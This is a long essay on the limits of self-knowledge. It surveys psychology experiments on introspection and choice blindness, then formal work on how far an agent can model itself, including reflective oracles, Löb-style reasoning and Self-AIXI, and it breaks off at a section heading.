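Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. Much of their evidence came from earlier experiments that had changed people's behavior without changing what they said about themselves. In one, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides of snakes and slides of the word "shock", which came with an electric shock. They also heard what they thought was their own heartbeat, which sped up for the word but not for the snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but thought they were noise. They had apparently concluded that snakes didn't frighten them much, yet they didn't report less fear when asked about it directly.

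Most of the comparable studies that Nisbett and Wilson found showed the same pattern. They asked the researchers for the correlation between what people did and what they reported. (A correlation of 1 means that two things rise and fall in exact step, and 0 means that they don't move together at all.) Three still had the data, and all three correlations were close to zero.

People can also miss a change in their own opinions. In a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, participants wrote essays against their own views. Those who thought they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the position in their essay. But when the researchers asked them what their opinion had been a week earlier, they gave their new one.

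In the best-known experiment, which they described more fully in 1978, Wilson and Nisbett laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. People explained their choices by the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

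Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by consulting a theory about what usually causes such choices. Someone may say she chose a pair of stockings for its knit rather than its position on the right, because only the knit seems a plausible reason to like it. On this account, her explanation will be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, but an onlooker with the same theory would do just as well.

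Some of this evidence is thin. A questionnaire may easily miss a small change in fear that shows up in behaviour. A reader commenting on an online essay, *The limits of introspection*, checked the claim that people hadn't realised a pill had affected how much shock they would tolerate. The reader found that the claim rested on unpublished data, which the 1977 paper described without statistics. Critics also reanalysed another of Nisbett's studies and found clear evidence that its participants had some access to their own mental processes.

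### Explaining a choice one didn't make

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it influenced, since some would have chosen the pair on the right anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals who gave reasons that couldn't be true. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) later explained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that they wanted to revive a line of research that nobody was continuing, even though the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent work on consciousness.

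In one experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive woman in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

Participants caught only 13 per cent of the 354 switches immediately. Including everyone who said later that they had noticed something raises the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Unlimited time to choose helped a little. Switches between women who looked quite different were no easier to catch than switches between similar ones. Yet 84 per cent of participants said in interviews afterwards that they would have noticed such a trick.

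Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the reasons people gave after their chosen photograph was switched and the reasons they gave when it wasn't. Some participants praised features that only the substituted face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a woman's smile, while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn.

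Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many participants miss such switches even when researchers take attention and engagement into account. Supermarket shoppers who tasted jams and smelled teas noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

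People can evidently give fluent, sincere reasons for a choice they never made, so we shouldn't take fluency or sincerity as a sign that a reason is correct. But this doesn't show that people invent their reasons when nobody has tricked them. A man holding a photograph can say what he likes about it just by looking. He first goes wrong by forgetting which face he chose, which is easy to do when the preference was between two strangers, took a few seconds to form and had no consequences.

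### When giving reasons makes choices worse

If people consult a theory when they explain themselves, thinking about reasons could make their judgments worse. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested this in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). They asked students to taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The correlation was 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second study, students choosing college courses also departed further from expert opinion if they had analysed their reasons.

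Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. Lumps are easy to describe, so a student may write that a jam is lumpy and then rate it lower for that, even though the texture hadn't bothered her before.

A student who disagrees with experts about jam isn't necessarily mistaken, since she is the one who will eat it. An earlier experiment by Wilson and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing people's ratings with their own behaviour. Participants rated how interesting they found some puzzles, and the researchers then recorded how long they played with each. The ratings predicted playing time much less accurately if people had first written down their reasons. Other studies found that people's stated attitudes fit their behaviour better when they focus on their feelings rather than their reasons.

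Putting a self-model into words may make it less accurate. A smoker who has to list her reasons for smoking may write down stress and nicotine because those are the reasons people usually give. If she then plans her month around stress, she may do worse than if she had relied on the vague unease she usually feels before a cigarette.

### What counts as a fair question

Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that poor questioning had often led psychologists to conclude that people were unaware of an influence. They said that a good test of awareness should give reliable results, and that researchers should ask about whatever actually guided the choice, soon after it was made and in conditions that help people remember.

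They thought the stocking experiment failed on relevance. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right, and changes her mind whenever the next pair seems no worse than her favourite so far. If all the pairs are identical, she will end up with the last one. She was judging quality throughout, so she is right to say that she didn't choose by position, but she doesn't know that her rule has this effect when the pairs are identical. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case fail to identify what introspection is supposed to be about.

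This defence is plausible, but it doesn't fully show that the shoppers knew why they chose. Someone who knowingly followed such a rule should have said the last pair seemed as good as the others. Instead, people said it was better made.

Newell and Shanks's article appeared with replies. Ryan Ogilvie and Peter Carruthers objected that a person may know afterwards what influenced her without having been conscious of it when she chose. Tim Rakow pointed out that a test of self-knowledge compares two reconstructions, one the researcher makes from a person's choices and one the person gives in words. If they don't match, the researcher's may be wrong.

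Rakow's point especially weakens studies from the 1970s and 1980s of how people choose among homes, jobs and similar options. The researchers generally assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. A man who looked only at the rent would therefore seem not to know how he had chosen, even if he told them exactly what he had done.

### A hundred choices and a questionnaire

Morris and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid this mistake. In two studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes, described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. In a third, people chose between real films described by nine attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they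 would have to describe it later.

Suppose a woman choosing between two homes gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. A is worth 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.62 to her and B is worth 0.555, so she takes A. Someone who cares equally about size and kitchens would take B. A computer can learn little about her weights from one choice, but from 100 it can estimate which weights fit her choices best.

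The researchers also allowed for three shortcuts. A person might decide on one attribute alone, treat every attribute she cares about as equally important, or notice which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. The full method of weighing and adding, the shortcuts, and their possible combinations made six methods in all. The full method best described only 40 per cent of participants.

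After their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and read a description of each shortcut to say whether they had used it. Morris and colleagues then calculated, for each person, the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine that the computer had fitted:

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
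|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average for each person's three weightiest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Reported the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The averages in the second row somewhat overstate people's self-knowledge, because many participants used only one attribute. If a man looks only at size, his fitted weights are 1 for size and 0 for everything else. To get a perfect correlation, he needs to know only that one fact about himself, and he is likely to know it if he adopted the rule on purpose. About half the participants in the studies of homes used only one attribute, as did 15 per cent in the film study.

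Without them, the average correlations fall by only about 0.05. A measure that pools everyone's weights falls further, from 0.65 to 0.44 in the first study of homes, but is still substantial. The correlations are also well above zero for the three attributes that mattered most to each person, so people were not merely good at naming the attributes they had ignored. The film study is probably the better guide to how well people know more complicated preferences, because few of its participants relied on one attribute.

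People knew less about their method. They were right two to three times as often as random guessing, which would have been right one time in six, but more than half of them still got some part of it wrong. Some of these apparent errors may have arisen because the computer misidentified the person's method. When Morris and colleagues tested it on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, it identified the right shortcuts in 80 to 90 per cent of cases.

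They also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results of the studies of homes. The average forecast for the correlation was 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. Experts had similarly underestimated payday borrowers. However, the decision scientists' average forecast for the share of people who would report the right method was 36 per cent, which was almost exactly correct.

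### Could an onlooker do as well?

A participant could guess without introspection that she prefers large homes to small ones, because most people do. To test how accurate such guesses could be, Morris and colleagues paired each new participant with someone from the earlier studies. These observers went through all 100 of the other person's choices, pressing the same buttons, and then described how that person had chosen. The researchers paid the observers a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not received.

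The choosers still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to report the right method. These results count against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that when people explain themselves correctly, they have only applied a theory that happened to be right.

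But the choosers may have had private evidence that didn't come from introspection. A woman who hated living in a small flat last year can infer that size mattered to her in the experiment. If choosers relied on such evidence, we would expect those with more experience of choosing homes or films to report their weights more accurately, but they didn't. We might also expect observers to do better with choosers of similar age and background, because they would be more likely to share those choosers' theories about themselves, but the observers did no better.

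A chooser could also remember which rows of the table she had looked at, something her observer never saw. And she may have settled early on a rule, such as "the biggest one, unless there's a main road", and followed it deliberately. People can usually state a rule they have set themselves. It would be more surprising if they could report weights they had never chosen.

To test this, Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues that change how people weigh attributes. The change would be hard to predict from general knowledge, so if people could report it, introspection would be the most likely explanation.

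### Motives that aren't on the list

The attributes in these studies were in plain view, and the questionnaire listed them again afterwards. Most were also harmless to admit caring about, such as kitchens. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report causes of this kind accurately, though they would have disagreed about how people do it.

A hidden motive is unlikely to be among the attributes anyone thinks to test. Suppose researchers offered the smoker 100 choices between cigarette breaks that differed in length, weather and brand. She might report the weight she gave each attribute almost perfectly, and they might conclude that she knows why she takes her breaks. But if they hadn't varied whether her colleague was there, his company would be missing from both her report and the weights they fitted to her choices. The method measures how well people know the influence of the attributes the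 researcher chose to test. It can't show whether there are other influences, which the psychologist Nick Chater doubts, or how many there are.

People may also have reasons not to know or admit a motive, like the students who kept their arms in cold water to get a sign that their hearts were healthy. Morris and colleagues accept that self-knowledge may be worse in social choices, where people might prefer to hide a bias or stay unaware of it. In speed-dating research by Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel, men typically said that looks were crucial to them, while women typically said that earning potential was. Their answers didn't predict whom they chose that evening or their dating behaviour over the next month.

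Choosing a school falls somewhere between choosing a home and choosing a date. Parents care a great deal about the choice, but they may not want to admit everything that sways them, such as how many pupils belong to ethnic minorities. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) studied 202 parents with children of high-school age. Each parent chose from 14 sets of three imaginary schools, which were described by seven attributes, including the number of ethnic-minority pupils. The parents then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute.

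The average correlation between the stated and fitted weights was 0.54. To find out how much of the shortfall came from imprecise measurement, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated parents who chose exactly by the weights the real parents had stated. Even with perfect self-knowledge, the simulated parents had a correlation of only 0.77. If the real parents had used their stated weights instead of their fitted ones, they would have picked a different school about one time in six.

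Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that parents have only limited knowledge of what drives their choices. Their correlations measure something different from those of Morris and colleagues, so the two findings can both be true even though they seem to conflict. Morris and colleagues compare the nine weights of one person, while Cash and Oppenheimer take one attribute at a time and test whether parents who say it matters more to them actually give it more weight than other parents do.

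Suppose all parents care a lot about graduation rates and little about other parents' reviews, and they all say so. Each parent's report would match her own weights closely, but the correlation across parents could be near zero because they hardly differ. So knowing what everyone knows counts as self-knowledge in one study but not in the other. Parents who use the percentage scale differently from one another also look less self-aware than they are.

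The school study may also underrate parents because it assumes they all choose by weighing each factor and adding up the results. The simulated parents did choose this way. A real parent who looked only at graduation rates, and said so, could seem less self-aware than she is because the fitting method wasn't designed to detect her shortcut.

In a further experiment, Cash and Oppenheimer gave some participants an overall grade for each school from an invented ratings website. These participants' self-knowledge was no better than that of people without the grade, and they gave the grade more weight than they realised. In the four groups that saw it, its average fitted weight ranged from 12 to 17 per cent, while the average weight they reported ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. This is some evidence that people can underestimate an influence even when it is on the list. But fitted weights in this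 study cannot be negative, so random error tends to inflate small ones, which may account for part of the gap.

### Learning to notice

Some motives may be hidden only because people are attending to something else. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (Morris, 2025) is named after an experiment in which people who were busy watching a ball game failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through it. Morris thinks people may miss events in their own minds in the same way. For example, a woman estimating how common murder is may go by how easily she can think of examples. She may not notice this, but perhaps she could if she paid attention. Morris doesn't expect attention to reveal everything. She would still have no idea how her memory finds the examples.

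If Morris is right, people could learn to report some motives that are now opaque to them. Cognitive behavioural therapy already relies on this idea when therapists teach patients to notice thoughts that pass too quickly to register. But Morris says his proposal has plenty of indirect evidence and very little direct evidence. Patients who feel they have discovered why they act as they do may be right, or they may have adopted their therapist's theory. Their sincerity doesn't show which, because the people who explained choosing a photograph they had not chosen were sincere too.

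Morris and colleagues found that the accuracy of people's reports varied from almost perfect to worse than chance, and that people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others. Differences in attention might explain this variation, although some of it could be measurement error. Researchers could test this explanation by training people to attend to their choices as they make them, then checking whether their reports come closer to the weights fitted to their choices.

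Training has improved language models' self-reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose according to random weights that the training examples never stated. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with those fitted to their choices. After training on examples of accurate reports, the correlation rose to about 0.75. *Self-Interpretability* doesn't claim that the models were introspecting.

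If the smoker paid attention just before a break, she might notice that she always looks to see whether her colleague is at his desk. She could also keep a record for a month of when she smoked and who was there. The record would let her infer her motive as an onlooker would and check what she thought she had noticed.

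## How much of itself an agent can represent

If the smoker kept a record or paid closer attention to herself, she might discover a motive she had missed. But some gaps in a self-model come from the limits of computation, and these would remain even if an agent could inspect every part of itself. Even a program whose only goal was money, with no conflicting or hidden motives, would have them.

There are three separate arguments for a limit on how much of itself an agent can represent. The agent may not have room for a complete description of itself. A forecast of its choice may change the choice. It may also have to decide how to decide before it can decide anything well.

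### No room for a full copy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game and can hold all of it in his mind, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. A complete model of that world would include a complete model of Emmy, which would have to be as big as she is and so could not fit inside her head.

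A machine with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states. A record of k bits can take only 2ᵏ values, so if k is smaller than n, some states must share a record. For example, a machine with 8 bits has 256 states and a 5-bit record has 32 values, so an average of eight states share each value. Recording the machine's full state would take all 8 bits, leaving no room to model anything else.

This assumes that the machine can be in any of its states. If the last four bits always copy the first four, only 16 states ever occur, and either half of the memory is a complete record of the whole. But such a machine holds only four bits of information. An agent can therefore keep a complete record of itself in one part of its memory only if the rest of its memory holds nothing that isn't already in the record.

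### A program that contains its own code

Programs can nevertheless contain complete descriptions of their own code. At first this seems impossible, since a program that stored its own text would be longer than that text, and would then have to store the longer text, and so on. The following instruction avoids the problem:

> Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

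Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quoted part. This works because they use the quoted phrase twice, once for each half of the result. The instruction only has to contain enough to rebuild itself, not a copy of the whole.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the recursion theorem. For any computation that takes the text of a program as input, some program carries out that computation on its own text. A program can therefore count the lines of its own code, search the code for errors, or run a copy of itself. Demski and Garrabrant use programs of this kind in their examples.

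The recursion theorem doesn't contradict the counting argument, because a program's code is only part of the state of the machine that runs it. A chess program might have a million bits of code and use a billion bits of memory while it examines a position. It has room to store its own code, but not a second copy of everything in its memory.

A program with access to its own code may still be unable to predict what it will do. If it tries to predict this by running a copy of itself, the copy will run another copy, and none of them will finish.

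The size argument shows that if an agent makes full use of its memory, its self-model must leave something out. It doesn't show that the agent must leave out its motives. The smoker's present bias β is a single number, and a program's whole utility function may take up very little space. Nor does the argument show that the self-model must be legible, since an incomplete description can still be far too long for anyone to use.

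### Forecasts that defeat themselves

If a man reads a forecast of whether he will turn left or right and always does the opposite, no definite forecast can be true, however much the forecaster knows about him. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to disprove it.

A forecaster who doesn't tell this man the forecasts can predict him perfectly well. The man can't do the same for himself if he acts on his own forecasts, even with more memory.

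An agent who acts against forecasts of his own choice can still be forecast accurately if the forecast can be a probability. Suppose he turns right when the forecast chance of "left" is above one half, turns left when it is below one half, and tosses a fair coin when it is exactly one half. A forecast of one half is then correct. If he always turned right at one half instead of tossing the coin, no forecast would be correct.

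Most people respond to forecasts less abruptly. Suppose the smoker relaxes when she expects to abstain and tries harder when she expects to smoke. If the forecast chance that she will smoke is p, her actual chance is 0.9 − 0.6p, which is 0.9 when the forecast is 0 and 0.3 when it is 1. The forecast is accurate only when p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so p is about 0.56. Whenever a person's response has no sudden jumps, at least one forecast is accurate.

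There may also be more than one accurate forecast. A more easily discouraged smoker might smoke if she expects to smoke and abstain if she expects to abstain, so either forecast would come true. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a forecaster could control such a person by choosing which forecast to announce. If she is forecasting for herself, she can know exactly how she responds to forecasts and still not know which one to believe.

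### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles extend the coin-toss solution to all programs at once. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs may be unable to answer. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea further.

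A program can ask the oracle whether the chance that some program will give a certain output is above a number p. It can ask this about itself, since by the recursion theorem it can refer to its own code. The oracle answers yes if the chance is above p and no if it is below. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (Some programs may run forever without giving an output. The oracle treats such a program as if it did give one, and divides the missing probability among the possible outputs.)

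A program can ask the oracle whether its own output is more likely than not to be "left", then output "right" if the answer is yes and "left" if it is no. If the oracle said yes more than half the time, "left" would be the less likely output, so the oracle should always say no. If it said yes less than half the time, "left" would be the more likely output, so it should always say yes. The oracle is therefore consistent only if it says yes exactly half the time. The chance of "left" is then exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

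A program can find its own probabilities to any precision by making repeated queries. For example, it can query whether the chance of "left" is above ½, then whether it is above ¾, halving the range each time. But the queries can never establish the exact value with certainty. If they could, the program could turn right whenever the chance of "left" was ½ or more and turn left otherwise, and then no value would be correct.

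An agent with a reflective oracle can have accurate beliefs about its own behaviour, even if the agent is contrary. But no ordinary program can do everything the oracle does. Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", which means a program can produce estimates that get closer and closer to the oracle's probabilities. However, nobody can tell at any stage how close the estimates are.

Wyeth and colleagues mainly use reflective oracles to study games in which each player tries to predict the others. Their results require every player to use the same oracle, which they find hard to justify for separate people. They think the assumption is more reasonable for a single agent predicting itself.

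### When knowing the choice spoils it

An agent can also have trouble comparing its options because it predicts its own choice correctly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that cares only about money and can take either $5 or $10. Suppose it knows that it will take the $10. To compare the options, it has to work out what would happen if it took the $5, which it considers impossible. The usual formula for conditional probability divides the probability that the agent takes the $5 and gets a given result by the probability that it takes the $5. Both probabilities are zero, so the formula gives no answer.

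An agent that reasons by proof can make a stranger mistake, taking $5 when it could take $10, even though it follows a rule that seems sensible. Suppose the agent knows its own code and looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

An agent choosing between $5 and $10 might look for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If it found one, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of the statement would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in standard logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The agent can therefore prove that the statement is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this about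 a statement can also prove the statement itself. The agent will therefore find the proof if it searches long enough, and it will take the $5.

People seem to avoid this mistake, but Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody yet understands how. One remedy for a program is to have it occasionally act at random, in a way it can't predict. It is then never certain what it will do, and it learns from experience what each option leads to.

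An unpredictable act may have different results from the same act done on purpose. A security guard who steals once at random may get away with it, but if he had meant to steal all along, an employer who could tell would not have hired him.

### Deciding how to decide

When working out the best action takes a lot of effort, an agent could instead look for the best method of choosing an action. But finding that method may also take a lot of effort, so the agent may then need a method for choosing methods, and so on without end. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) treats this regress as one of the paradoxes. Mongin discusses it in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* while questioning whether an agent that optimises must be rational.

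In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) imagines an agent choosing between $100 and a prize worth nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows the number and the rules, so in a sense it has all the information it needs, but it hasn't worked out whether the number is prime. It knows exactly which question it can't answer, unlike the man who never thought about missing interruptions at work.

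Suppose the agent thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not, so that the prize is worth $100 on average. A program that tests the number costs $10 to run. If it works, the agent can choose the better option every time, which is worth $150 on average. But the agent thinks there is only an even chance that the program can handle such a large number. It could also pay $3 for a manual that would tell it whether the program can. Its options are then worth:

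| What the agent does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Takes the $100 | 100 |
| Runs the program | ½ × 150 + ½ × 100 − 10 = 115 |
| Reads the manual, and runs the program only if it will work | ½ × 140 + ½ × 100 − 3 = 117 |

The agent should read the manual. It may be unsure whether the manual is reliable, but it may also have ways to check.

Lipman describes the regress as a search for a fixed point. A theorist starts with the agent's options, adds the agent's uncertainty about them, and then adds as further options every way the agent could reduce that uncertainty. The theorist repeats this with the enlarged set. A fixed point is a set of options that another round would leave unchanged.

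Lipman shows that going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on forever may not reach a fixed point. Even when the theorist combines all those levels, the agent may be uncertain how to choose from the whole collection. Lipman proves that the process always reaches a fixed point if the theorist continues far enough beyond the infinite sequence. The resulting model includes every way the agent has of improving its own decision. Lipman argues that the theorist can then assume the agent takes whichever option seems best to it, because an agent that did anything else would be acting on a whim.

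The theorist uses these levels to find a model that leaves nothing out, and the agent doesn't go through them itself. Lipman's result shows that such a model exists, but not that a bounded agent could store or search it. The final assumption also lets the agent recognise the option that seems best to it without further effort, however many options there are.

A real agent has to stop assessing its methods at some point. It might read the manual without checking whether the manual is reliable, or take the $100 without thinking any further. Either way, it relies on at least one method it hasn't assessed, so its self-model is incomplete in this respect too.

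### Modelling oneself as something simpler

One way researchers have designed agents to work within these limits is to give them a model of their later decisions that is simpler than their current reasoning. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) does this with a network of charts, each showing what an agent can choose, what else might happen, and how the two affect its payoff. An agent using one chart can believe that someone else, or the agent itself, will use a different one.

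Their example is a toothpaste company whose executives must decide whether to advertise and then whether to increase production. The chance of high sales is 0.5 without an advertisement and 0.7 with one. But the executives know that once they have paid for an advertisement, they will believe that the chance is 0.9. The network therefore has an accurate chart, which they use for the first decision, and a biased one, which they expect to use for the second if they advertise. With the following profits, we can work out what they should do:

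| Plan | Profit if sales are high | Profit if sales are low | True average | Average as it will seem to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise and increase production | 70 | −120 | 13 | 51 |
| Advertise only | 50 | −40 | 23 | 41 |
| Increase production only | 80 | −60 | 10 | 10 |
| Do neither | 60 | −30 | 15 | 15 |

The best plan is to advertise without increasing production, but the executives know they wouldn't stick to it. If they advertise, they will also increase production and make only 13 on average. So they do neither, and make 15. They reason like a sophisticated person with present bias, who rejects a plan because she knows she won't carry it out.

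(These are Gal and Pfeffer's profits except for the −120, which is −70 in their paper. With −70, advertising and increasing production would make 28 on average, more than any other plan, and their conclusion that the company shouldn't advertise wouldn't follow.)

Gal and Pfeffer distinguish an agent's best strategy from the one it will actually follow, which may mix the best strategy with other behaviour. Suppose a baseball manager's best strategy is to call a certain pitch 20 per cent of the time, but he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he will give in to social pressure and call it regardless. He should expect to call it with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44, and take that into account when planning the previous pitch.

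An agent in one of these networks can model itself as using a second chart, and in that chart as using a third, but the chain must not return to an earlier chart. Gal and Pfeffer forbid such loops because they would make the agent's belief about its own choice depend on itself. They allow loops that pass through other people, so Alice can model Bob as modelling Alice.

The self-model contains the procedures the agent may follow later and the probability of each. It leaves out the agent's current reasoning and needn't explain the bias. It is also easy to read, since the executives could draw it on a sheet of paper. Gal and Pfeffer show how to translate such a network into a game of the kind Harsanyi studied, but the game may be exponentially larger than the network.

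However, someone has to specify the bias in the network, and the members of the Midwestern gym would probably have made it too small.

### Following whatever has kept its promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts with an offer that no perfectly self-aware program could handle. The program can take a sure payment of ½ or a box. The box contains 1 if the program takes the sure payment when run on this problem, and nothing if it takes the box. Whichever option the program knew it would take, it would want the other.

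Their agent avoids the contradiction because it doesn't try to work out what it will choose. It faces a long series of decisions and learns only from the payments it receives. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates what it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain payment. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent rational if it meets two requirements:

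- In the long run, its estimates aren't too high on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it again and again by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the payments fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An agent can meet both requirements by keeping an account for each hypothesis and holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the smaller of the payment it promises and the balance in its account. The agent follows the highest bidder, deducts the bid from that hypothesis's account, and adds the payment it actually receives. It also adds a small allowance to every account each round so that no hypothesis is permanently excluded.

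Suppose one hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises 0.5, and another recommends the box and promises 0.9. The box is empty whenever the agent takes it, so the second hypothesis's account loses the whole bid each time that hypothesis wins. The first hypothesis's account breaks even. Suppose also that in round n the agent adds 1/n to the first account and 1/(4n) to the second, which fits an example scheme from Oesterheld and colleagues. The agent then tries the box at around rounds 4, 33 and 250, and less and less often after that. Its average payment approaches ½, the most it can get.

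This is an example of a more general theorem. If one option always gives at least a certain reward, and the agent can easily identify both the option and the amount, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run. The agent can also learn how to value bets on facts it has no time to compute. If it bets repeatedly on distant binary digits of π and can't predict them better than chance, it learns that such a bet is worth ½ and prefers a guaranteed 0.6.

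Many theories of learning use a different standard, under which an agent should minimise the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by always taking the same option. With the box, an agent can narrow this gap by earning less. An agent that always takes the sure payment earns ½ a round, but the box it left behind contained 1 each time, so the gap is ½. An agent that takes each option half the time, at random, earns only ¼ a round, but its gap is also only ¼, because either option alone would have paid it ½ on average. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore don't require their agents to randomise.

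The agent's self-model consists of its estimate of the next reward and a record of how much reward it has received when following each hypothesis. It leaves out the agent's code, the rewards it would have received from options it didn't take, and any forecast of its choice apart from the choice itself. It can't include a hypothesis that does everything the agent does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an agent that tests every hypothesis a program can compute within a certain time must itself take longer than that, although the difference can be very small.

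These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent may do badly for any number of rounds first. It also considers only the immediate reward, not how its choice will affect later ones, so it wouldn't be much help to someone planning a month without alcohol.

### Predicting one's own policy

AIXI is a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It starts by considering every environment that a program could produce, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it gains experience. It then searches through all its possible future actions to find the best plan. No computer could run AIXI, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant therefore use it as an example of an agent that, like Alexei, stands outside its world.

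*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, describes Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces search with predictions of its own behaviour. It has a weighted list of policies it might be following, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. To evaluate an action, it uses the list to predict what it would do afterwards, and works out how much reward would follow. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, then treats that action as further evidence about which policy it is following.

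Suppose such an agent can start a task or take a sure payment of 7. Once it has started, finishing brings 10 and giving up brings nothing. It gives equal weight to two policies that start tasks equally often, one that always finishes them and one that finishes half of them. It therefore predicts a 0.75 probability of finishing. This makes starting worth 7.5, so it starts. It then finishes, because 10 is better than nothing. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the policy that always finishes rises from one half to two-thirds, and the predicted probability of finishing next time rises to 0.83.

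Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. They also tested simplified versions of both agents in five environments. The self-predicting version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

If the sure payment in the example is 8 instead of 7, the agent takes it, because it estimates that starting is worth only 7.5. It would finish any task it started, but it never starts one, so it never learns this. It loses 2 each time because it underestimates how likely it is to finish. Catt and colleagues exclude such cases with one of their conditions, that the agent is "sensible off-policy". This means roughly that its losses wouldn't be much greater after actions it doesn't take than after those it does. They conjecture that Self-AIXI usually meets this condition.

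The agent's own policy must also be on its list. Catt and colleagues suggest adding it, but this is circular, because adding a policy changes the agent's predictions, which may change its policy. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle. Their list contains every policy that a program could follow with the oracle's help. They prove that a program with the oracle can combine all these policies into one prediction and then choose the best action, so the resulting policy is already on the list. The proof covers environments that use the same oracle and suitable classes of computable environments.

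Wyeth and colleagues don't deal with the other condition, which they call "slightly unnatural". They note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. So although Self-AIXI can now have consistent beliefs about itself, nobody has proved that it escapes the trap.

Self-AIXI's self-model assigns a probability to each action the agent might take in any situation. It leaves out the reasons for those actions, including the fact that the agent will pick whichever one seems best at the time. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that human planning may be similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. A smoker who planned this way would expect to smoke at four o'clock because she usually does, and her forecast would be just as good if she had never wondered whether she goes out for the nicotine or to see her colleague.

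## Whether acting well requires a model of one's own motives

There are two arguments that a smoker needs to know why she smokes to act well. Engineers and computer scientists have argued that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, and a person who controls herself might seem to be an example. Philosophers and psychologists have argued that people must be able to state their motives to plan and cooperate.

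### Good regulators

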